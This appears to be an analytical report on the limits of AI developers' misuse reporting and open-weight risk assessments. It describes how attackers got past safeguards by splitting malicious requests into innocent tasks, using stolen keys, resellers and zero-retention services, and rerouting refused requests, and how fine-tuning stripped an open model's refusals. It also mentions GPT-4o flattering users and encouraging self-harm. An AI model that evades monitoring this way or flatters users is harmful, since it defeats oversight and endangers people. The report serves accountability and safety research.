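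The results also apply to only one version of a model. OpenAI described Astra as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but according to thezvi, OpenAI found about eleven weeks later that jailbreak resistance had worsened in the GPT-6.2 models, and it had to adjust what they refuse. OpenAI caught the problem before release, which is a point in favour of testing, but the drop in resistance also means that good results for Astra are weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

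Field evidence can also come from an earlier model. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol by September, and Astra's safeguards build on Sol's. OpenAI could have reported how many accounts it acted against for cyber misuse of Sol, what share of Sol's traffic it could analyse across sessions, and how many serious cases it learned about from victims or police before its own monitors found them. It already uses its investigations team's work to build tests for the misuse monitor, so it has at least some of these records.

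## What do published misuse reports say about cases they could have missed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some evidence from real use in separate misuse reports, but none of them estimates how much misuse it missed. Some of the reports are detailed enough to include the addresses of attackers' servers. Anthropic also names several kinds of misuse that its safeguards handled badly.

### How the companies choose their cases

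The table compares Anthropic's September 2026 report with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and the February and May 2026 editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Operations it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 | Its latest disruptions | The last quarter of 2025, then the months after the February edition |
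| Products | Claude | ChatGPT and, in at least one case, the API | Gemini, plus evidence from break-ins at other organisations |
| Cases chosen | The most notable and novel | Cases that show how malicious users combine AI with other tools | Early signs of how attackers use AI |
| Rate of misuse, or share of use checked | None | None | None |

The published cases reflect the companies' choices more than how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic describes ten surveillance operations but only one scam, although scams are almost certainly far more common. OpenAI's February report covers four influence operations, two scams and one attempt to approach US officials and analysts. It includes no hacking cases, so someone who read only that report might conclude that nobody was using ChatGPT for hacking.

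The totals that companies publish mostly count what they have reported. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That number leaves out any network that OpenAI shut down without reporting. When OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation in October 2026, it didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

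Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make attack tools such as malware. That percentage applies only to the accounts Anthropic caught. People who wrote malware may be over-represented among them, because a request for malware is easier to recognise than a request to list the machines on a network.

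Through Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins at other organisations, Google has a source of evidence that the other two lack. Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Mandiant's work for its May edition, as well as on Gemini and its own research. Mandiant's investigators can find signs of AI in an attack whichever company made the model. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* describes a newer edition as covering misuse of both Gemini and non-Google tools. Evidence from victims is one of the few ways to learn about use that developers cannot observe, although an attacker's files may not show which model wrote them, or whether a model did.

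### Misuse that Anthropic finds hard to see

Most of the limits Anthropic states concern activity outside Claude. It says it loses sight of an influence operation once the campaign is live. It couldn't tell what share of Russian state media's output had passed through Claude, and it had only a limited view of a missile programme in Yemen whose engineers used Claude to write guidance software. Banning the users may not end such projects. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, and a consultant for Mali's intelligence service had used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform that runs on local models.

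Anthropic also describes misuse that got past its safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less effective once the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A Russian procurement manager, probably buying for defence customers, asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic says this kind of misuse is particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane.

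The scam case shows that fraud can be hard to detect from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to networks of resellers. Anthropic often shuts down such accounts through general enforcement against account abuse, so it may end some frauds without recording them as frauds.

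### Two statements about Fable and Mythos

At the start of its report, Anthropic writes that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model by harvesting its answers without permission. In the chapter on hacking, Anthropic writes that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos". The first statement is about the cases Anthropic chose to publish. The second sounds like a finding about all use of these models, but it appears in a sentence about the published hacking cases, so Anthropic may have meant only those.

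If it did mean only those, the second statement is very weak evidence. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was available for about 12 of the report's 39 weeks. The hacking chapter describes six groups, and if Anthropic had found them at an even pace, about two would fall in those 12 weeks. Suppose Fable accounted for 10% of Claude's use (an invented figure). Even if hackers had used Fable at the same rate as everyone else, only about 0.2 published cases would be expected to involve it, with an 83% chance of none.

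If Anthropic meant that it had found no hacker at all on these models, the evidence is much stronger. The 832 bans in the earlier study amount to about 16 a week, or about 190 in 12 weeks. With 10% of use, Fable should have accounted for about 19 of them. Several accounts may belong to one group, but finding none would still suggest that hackers avoided Fable or that its safeguards stopped them.

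Fable's actual share may have been well below 10%. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, and several large companies restricted their use of Fable because of the retention rule. But the rule was in force for all 12 weeks, so the finding is more reliable for the use that did take place.

The short period is also a problem because investigators can take a long time to find an operation. According to CNA, the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had been placing articles under fake journalists' names since July 2025. A group that began using Fable in July 2026 might not appear in a misuse report until 2027.

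One case is hard to reconcile with the broader meaning. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing a new model. It gave up after Anthropic's safeguards weakened the attempt, and its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is probably the exception in Anthropic's first statement, and Anthropic treats it as distillation rather than hacking.

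Zhipu's retreat supports Anthropic's explanation that its safeguards work, but it also suggests that some misuse moved to other models instead of stopping. Similarly, when a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mostly clerical help there. Moving to weaker models limits the harm, but the retention rule doesn't cover those models.

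### Three weeks on a victim's key

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's API key for roughly three weeks. With it, they broke into a French retail chain, probed a company that provides online identity services, and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also kept developing an online shop for stolen payment cards.

The extra requests may not have stood out among the owner's own. If the company normally sent 20,000 requests a day and the attackers added 500 (both invented figures), traffic would rise by 2.5%, less than many companies' ordinary daily variation.

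According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at someone else's expense, and leave investigators to trace the activity to the legitimate owner. The owner is therefore often better placed than Anthropic to notice the theft, for example from an unexpected bill or requests that none of its staff recognise.

A French-speaking hacktivist ran a whole campaign on stolen keys for a month. The hacktivist built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, then rotated through the working ones so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. An attacker who works this way can switch to another key when an owner cancels one.

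Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to either case. It might have been automated monitoring, a complaint from a key's owner or a tip from one of the hacked organisations. If it was a complaint or a tip, the monitoring missed the misuse for weeks.

### Resellers and illicit distillation

The clearest published figures on resold access come from Anthropic's cases of illicit distillation, in which an AI company sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The companies Anthropic accuses are in China, where it doesn't sell access, so they mostly used unauthorised resellers. The table shows the traffic Anthropic attributes to five of them.

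| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

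Together these total about 190 million exchanges, more than the 133 million in the contractors' gap. Anthropic could count this traffic, but banning accounts didn't always stop it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some accounts in that second pool were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Some people whose requests reached Claude didn't know they were using it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded customers' questions to its own model, Kimi, on to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera records and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could read the request, but it came through Moonshot and a false account, so the user would probably not notice if Anthropic banned the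 account.

Anthropic also found an account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it, because the work had legitimate uses and focused on weakening a virus. To a reviewer looking at the whole account, the customers would have looked like one very active user with an unusual mix of interests.

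Resale is hardest to investigate when combined with zero data retention (ZDR). In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. The platform disguised its location and used a ZDR service to hide what its customers asked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with ZDR.

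Resale can therefore bring misuse into a respectable firm's ZDR traffic, as stolen keys can. Anthropic discovered this platform because a real-time classifier blocked one request. The platform's developers then changed their software so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model, and in testing they counted it as a failure if such a request reached Claude. As a result, Anthropic would see fewer blocked requests from the platform, and misuse would appear in its records to have fallen.

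In the same chapter, Anthropic reports that it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Few other counts in the report cover a fixed period and a defined group of users. However, this count omits any activity that Anthropic had not linked to those institutions, and resellers exist partly to prevent such links.

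### Who noticed first?

Cases that outsiders found first show most directly what a company's monitoring missed. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian who was using Claude to produce daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, which led Anthropic to an operation posting fake grassroots comments about Kenyan politics. An outside tip also revealed that contractors had been using an API key they weren't supposed to have.

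Two tips out of nine aren't enough to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic would also have to publish how many tips it received about operations it was already investigating, which the report presumably describes as internal discoveries. Anthropic and outsiders both saw at least one operation. In July 2026 Microsoft described an attack on hotel Wi-Fi networks, a method that Anthropic links to a Russian espionage group it had caught using Claude. Anthropic doesn't say which company noticed the group first.

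Malicious users sometimes reveal activity that a company couldn't otherwise see. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later the same user asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI learned from them that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. The reports also described a staff of hundreds and the use of AI models on the group's own computers. If the user had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI would have known only that ChatGPT had refused a request.

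The Russian group that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 made the same mistake. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), its members used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often to generate fake material. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. But the reports weren't reliable evidence of what the group had done, because its members, according to CNA, asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for.

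### Can the companies' usage studies fill the gap?

Readers can't turn a number of cases into a rate without knowing how much use there was. AI companies publish studies of how people use their models, but these don't cover every way people access them. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations sampled the consumer plans and excluded business, enterprise and education accounts. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude for work, began with conversations from its Free and Pro plans and later added traffic from its own API.

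These choices are reasonable for economists who want to know what people do with chatbots, but they leave out many of the customers for whom the companies store the least usage data.

### A warning or a measurement?

A company can fairly reply that a misuse report is meant to warn people, not to measure misuse. Anthropic's report includes lists of domains and network addresses that other companies can block. OpenAI writes that it shares its findings so that industry and society can identify and avoid such threats. A random sample of banned accounts would be better for estimating misuse, but it would probably contain a lot of repetitive spam and teach defenders little. Publishing how well each route is monitored could also help attackers find the least monitored one.

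These are good reasons to select cases as the companies do, but the companies sometimes also use what their investigators have found as evidence that the danger is limited. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that in February 2026 Google's group wrote that it hadn't yet observed state-backed hackers or influence operations achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Three months later, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The two statements are consistent, since one exploit may not change the threat fundamentally, but a reader in February could easily have taken "not yet observed" to mean that nothing like this was happening.

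Anthropic opened its August 2025 misuse report by calling its measures against misuse "generally effective", and it repeated the phrase in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The measures may be effective, but a collection of cases that got past them can't establish that. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview nevertheless cited threat intelligence in support of its "very low" weapons rating. Threat intelligence can help find particular attackers, but how much it lowers a rating should depend on how many attackers it would miss, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of that.

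News coverage can make the findings sound more conclusive, whether reassuring or alarming. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, accurately repeats the statement that only one published case involved the newest models, but its headline omits that several of the operations ran for weeks before they were blocked. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* wrongly says that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons. Anthropic described research that could support weapons development and said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm.

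Anthropic also concludes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, and says this is partly because it sees many of them while their operators are still preparing the material. An operation stopped early will have a small audience partly because Anthropic stopped it, so these cases can't show how far the ones it missed have spread. OpenAI gave the Russian operation it exposed in October the second-highest score on a scale of impact, which was the highest score it had ever given. By the time it banned the accounts, the group had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to the news by proposing an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters.

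## How do developers judge misuse of models whose weights anyone can download?

A developer gets no logs from copies of a model that people run on their own machines, so it has no usage records on which to base a misuse report. Before it publishes the weights, it can test how much harm a determined attacker could do with the model. Afterward, it can look for indirect signs of misuse, such as modified copies that people share online. OpenAI, Meta and Zhipu have each described how they approached releasing an open-weight model, and they relied on different evidence.

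OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assesses two models the company released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran the tests behind that assessment at OpenAI, on the larger model, and describe them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Meta rated Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer, in its model card, which is copied on the page *Muse Glimmer 30B* by Unsloth, a company that repackages open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious release. Zhipu staff helped write the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

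| | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a risk assessment? | Yes, in the card and the paper | Yes, a short one in the card | The framework describes the steps of the release but gives no results or rating |
| Does the developer admit that it can't monitor use? | Not directly | Not in the card | Yes, for open-weight models in general |
| Does it admit that it can't recall the model? | In effect; the paper cites a "lack of meaningful post-release interventions" | Not in the card | Yes, for open-weight models in general |
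| What does the decision to release rest on? | Training the model to do harm, then comparing it with other models | Test scores next to those of other open models, and the rating of a stronger Meta model | Tests by vetted partners, then access in stages |

### Training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach the High level in biology or hacking. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model this good from scratch but could train an existing one further.

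The researchers first used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for certain answers, to make the model comply with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero without any loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked on expert questions and on lab protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice puzzles and gave it a terminal with common hacking tools.

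The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in lab protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

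Training gpt-oss-120b for hacking barely helped. It remained below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

Like Anthropic's argument for its weaker models, this conclusion applies equally to use that nobody can see. An argument based on blocking misuse would no longer hold once someone downloads the model, because they can delete any classifier that comes with the weights.

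Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those, which strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss-120b added little. But they also had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss-120b than they did. That weakens their conclusion that the model is below High, and it may not have been far below. The retrained model roughly matched o3 in SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its products, as High in biology less than three weeks before.

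Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought so many attempts would deter someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed, but that a well-funded attacker could afford them when searching published code for flaws. This result matters more for a downloaded model than for a hosted one, because a developer could notice a customer making hundreds of attempts on its service, but nobody would see them on the attacker's own machine.

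### How long does the conclusion last?

A developer of a hosted model can correct a bad judgment. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back. OpenAI's August 2025 judgment about misuse of that model therefore also has to hold for training methods and tools that people invent later.

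The models used for comparison also change. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two of the three open models in OpenAI's tests, came out too late for SecureBio's tests. Once stronger open models exist, attackers have less reason to use gpt-oss-120b, so the danger added by that release may shrink. But the total danger grows, and comparing each release with the previous ones can hide this. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks serious danger, and the best open model scores 50. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the last, each could truthfully write that its model barely improves on what is already available, but the tenth model would score 80.

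Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk, so OpenAI's test against the High level matters more than the comparison with other open models. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because everyone from casual users to well-funded teams gets the same weights, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't remove them.

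An absolute limit will become harder to meet. In August 2025, OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be well below its High level for hacking. By September 2026, it had placed Astra at Critical, the level above High. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. If that still holds, open models with abilities like Astra's could arrive in 2027, and their developers could no longer use OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss.

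### Borrowing a rating from a hosted model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a version of OpenAI's method. When Meta considers releasing a model's weights, it trains the model in dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. But the framework applies only to "Frontier AI", which broadly means models that may be more dangerous than existing ones or that took a very large amount of computing to train. Meta decided that Muse Glimmer did not meet this definition because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, Meta's hosted model. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated its risk as "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

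Only the weapons rating rests on tests of Glimmer itself. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37.0%, between two open models of about the same size, Qwen3.6-27B (33.7%) and Gemma4-31B (43.5%). Kimi K3, a larger open model, scored 48.0% and beat Glimmer on all six of the tests Meta lists. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". It doesn't say in the card whether it trained Glimmer toward harm before testing it, and refers readers to its Muse Spark report for its methods. If Meta tested only the version it released, an attacker could probably get more from the model than these scores suggest, as gpt-oss-120b's gains in biology show.

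Meta inferred Glimmer's hacking rating from Muse Spark's, reasoning that a weaker model can't be riskier. But Meta's framework calls for hacking tests with further training only when outsiders will be able to train the model themselves. A hosted model's rating may therefore not account for the hacking ability someone could add by training a downloaded model. This probably matters little for Glimmer, because even OpenAI's extensive training hardly improved gpt-oss-120b at hacking, but it would matter more for a model close to the threshold.

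According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for either Muse Spark or its Contemplating version. Meta lowered the rating to moderate by adding safeguards, some of which a person with the weights could remove, so it could not have reused that rating for a model anyone can download. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported in August that Meta had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. To do so under its own rules, Meta would need either tests that rule out high risk without safeguards or safeguards that survive further training, which current ones often don't.

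The safeguard most likely to survive tampering is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a model can't be made to recall what it never learned. It also protects every copy, including those nobody knows about. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, roughly halving some of its biology data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI hadn't reduced. Casper and colleagues describe experiments that worked better, mainly ones that removed material on a whole scientific field. An attacker can still give a filtered model the missing documents to read.

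### What can a developer learn by releasing in stages?

Zhipu first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely, including through its API, and published the full weights last. While a model is available only through the developer's servers, the developer has logs and can look for misuse. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release partly because a developer that sees unexpected uses at this stage can still change its plans.

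Offering a model through an API first is the closest a developer can get to evidence from real use before publishing the weights, but people who want privacy have good reason to wait for the download. Investigators can also need many months to find an operation, so a trial period of a few weeks would mainly reveal careless or blatant misuse. Tse and colleagues don't report how long Zhipu's API stage lasted or what the company saw during it.

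### Signs of misuse after release

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that indirect signals "do not close the visibility gap", but think these signals can reveal types of misuse that developers should prepare for.

Developers can look at how people misuse similar hosted models. If scammers use ChatGPT to write messages in a certain style, some probably use gpt-oss the same way. This helps OpenAI predict what people will attempt with gpt-oss, but not how often, because people OpenAI has banned may be the most likely to switch to a downloaded model. Companies that host open-weight models for others could provide more direct evidence if they keep flagged traffic. AWS's rule for OpenAI's models doesn't require this for gpt-oss.

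Modified copies show what people want from a model. Casper and colleagues write that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Others can download a public copy without refusals, but its existence doesn't show whether the people downloading it are novelists, security researchers or criminals. The most dangerous copies may never be made public.

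Download counts give a rough idea of how far a model has spread. On Hugging Face, the page for Meta's *Muse Glimmer* appeared to show about 521,000 downloads in August 2026. That number would leave out copies from other pages, such as Unsloth's repackaged version. It may also differ from the number of users, because one person may download a model twenty times and one company may serve a million customers from a single download. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to a usage policy before a download, which can record who obtained the model, but anyone can pass on a copy afterward.

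A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output that identifies the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) discusses watermarks in AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent and in AI-generated child abuse images. A developer could search public websites for its watermark to see where its model's images spread, but it couldn't see images that people keep private. Police might find those on a seized computer. Studies disagree about whether further training removes a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't rule out that the model made an image.

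Developers can also share incident reports. These can reveal attacks that no developer observed, as Mandiant's investigations do for Google, but only after somebody has noticed the harm and worked out that AI was involved. Shared reports are therefore better evidence that a kind of misuse exists than that it is rare.

### Counting sexual deepfake tools from outside

One kind of misuse leaves enough public traces for outsiders to count. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied which open-weight video models people use to make sexual videos of real people without their consent. They couldn't count those videos directly, so they counted sexual content in general and assumed that a model popular for one would be popular for the other.

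They chose ten families of video models that each had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then searched more than 50 sites, apps and chat groups for ones where they could count search results separately for sexual and non-sexual content. Most did not allow this, and they settled on six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai, and an archive of Civitai material. For each family, they compared its shares of the sexual and non-sexual results. The table shows the four families that they say people use disproportionately for sexual content, with the sexual share first.

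| Model family | Search results on Reddit | Model variants on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% against 16% | 62% against 41% | 94% against 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% against 24% | 8% against 9% | Not available |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% against 9% | 16% against 24% | 5% against 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% against 11% | 6% against 3% | 1% against 6% |

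There is strong evidence that a few models dominate. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for almost all the videos on Civitai, both sexual and non-sexual, so much of its lead in sexual videos comes from general popularity. It is the only family with a higher sexual share on all three measures. The other three families are each ahead on only one, so the evidence that people use them disproportionately for sexual content is rather weak.

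These are shares of the results for ten models, so they don't show how many abusive videos exist or whether the number is growing. As evidence of growth, Kamachee and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images online, which discovered 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. A percentage that large usually means that the earlier number was small, and better searching could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

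The method works because people who make sexual videos often share their modified models openly and name the model they started from. Someone planning a biological attack wouldn't do this, so a similar search for weapons misuse would find little even if it were happening. The method also works less well for hosted models. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of people using DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI kept on its own servers, to make sexual images of particular people at scale. They credit its safeguards and may be right, but nobody could post modified copies of DALL-E 2, so there were also fewer traces to find.

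Developers can still be faulted, because any of them could have run the study's searches for its own model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss wouldn't have detected this kind of harm either, since a model can be far below every weapons threshold and still be very good at producing humiliating videos. Kamachee and colleagues describe an earlier example, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022 with a filter for sexual images that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. The company did not publicly report testing whether people could use the model for sexual abuse, and modified versions became common tools for such abuse.

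Developers have one good reason not to test part of this risk. Checking whether a model can produce child abuse images may mean producing them, which is a crime. According to Mai and colleagues, a 2026 law lets the government authorise organisations to run such tests in England and Wales, but the scheme is not yet working, and the United States has no equivalent. Developers don't have that reason to avoid counting the modified copies that others have published, which Kamachee and colleagues did largely by using search boxes.

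## What have independent reviewers said, and what do they ask developers to disclose?

Misuse of a hosted model leaves few public traces of the kind Kamachee and colleagues could count, so outside reviewers have either asked a company for private evidence or assessed the documents it publishes. They have criticised many things, including risk limits that nobody can measure and conclusions that go further than the evidence. But when a company reports finding little misuse, reviewers have rarely examined that finding or asked how much of the company's traffic it covers.

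### What Anthropic showed METR

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the private evidence METR received, including an internal review of the Risk Report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. From an earlier review, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from another report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

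The survey was Anthropic's main evidence, because most of its tests of its models' ability to work independently had become too easy. Sixteen employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that these answers alone are compatible with any chance from 0% to 50%, so they can't establish that the risk is very low.

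Five employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and it expected the company to correct this. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result toward lower risk.

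METR wrote that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five employees, but it couldn't rule this out because it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but had too little expertise in those fields to investigate, and it asked Anthropic to argue the point explicitly.

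Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

The absence of reports is good evidence that no model has automated a whole field of science, because other scientists would see the results even if the developer had no record of the prompts. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has used Claude to plan a poisoning, because someone who did would try to keep it secret. METR's reasoning therefore can't be used to support Anthropic's rating for weapons misuse.

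A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, block its publication entirely. Anthropic did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Did anyone outside review the weapons sections?

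METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. One of them contained the rating that Anthropic raised after discovering that its classifiers had been off for about 50,000 contractors.

A review like METR's might not have found that gap anyway. METR mostly checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its argument, and Anthropic seems not to have known about the gap when the review began in March. To find it, a reviewer would have needed a list of every way people accessed the models and proof that the classifiers were running on each.

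SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra, may have examined one of the weapons sections too. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites SecureBio's report on "a recent Anthropic Risk Report" to show how an assessor could see a company's private data and still publish conclusions about the risk. But the post doesn't identify the Risk Report or repeat SecureBio's findings, so it doesn't establish that anyone outside Anthropic tested the February rating.

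The post itself relies on public evidence, and most of its criticism concerns Anthropic's tests. Only three experts gave feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 would help with chemical weapons. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the post estimates that Anthropic gave human participants 2 to 10 times more resources than the model, so the model's score may understate its ability. The post calls for an outside assessor to see all the private data behind a rating and ask follow-up questions. For a rating that depends on classifiers, that data should include test scores, where the classifiers run, and which customers are exempt.

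Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and thezvi thinks it should request one for the next report.

Anthropic also showed its September 2026 misuse report to an outside reviewer before releasing it. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes the reviewer, Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, calling the report's findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. His quoted comments are about the cases Anthropic found, and a reader of a draft could not estimate how many it missed.

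### Scoring what companies promise

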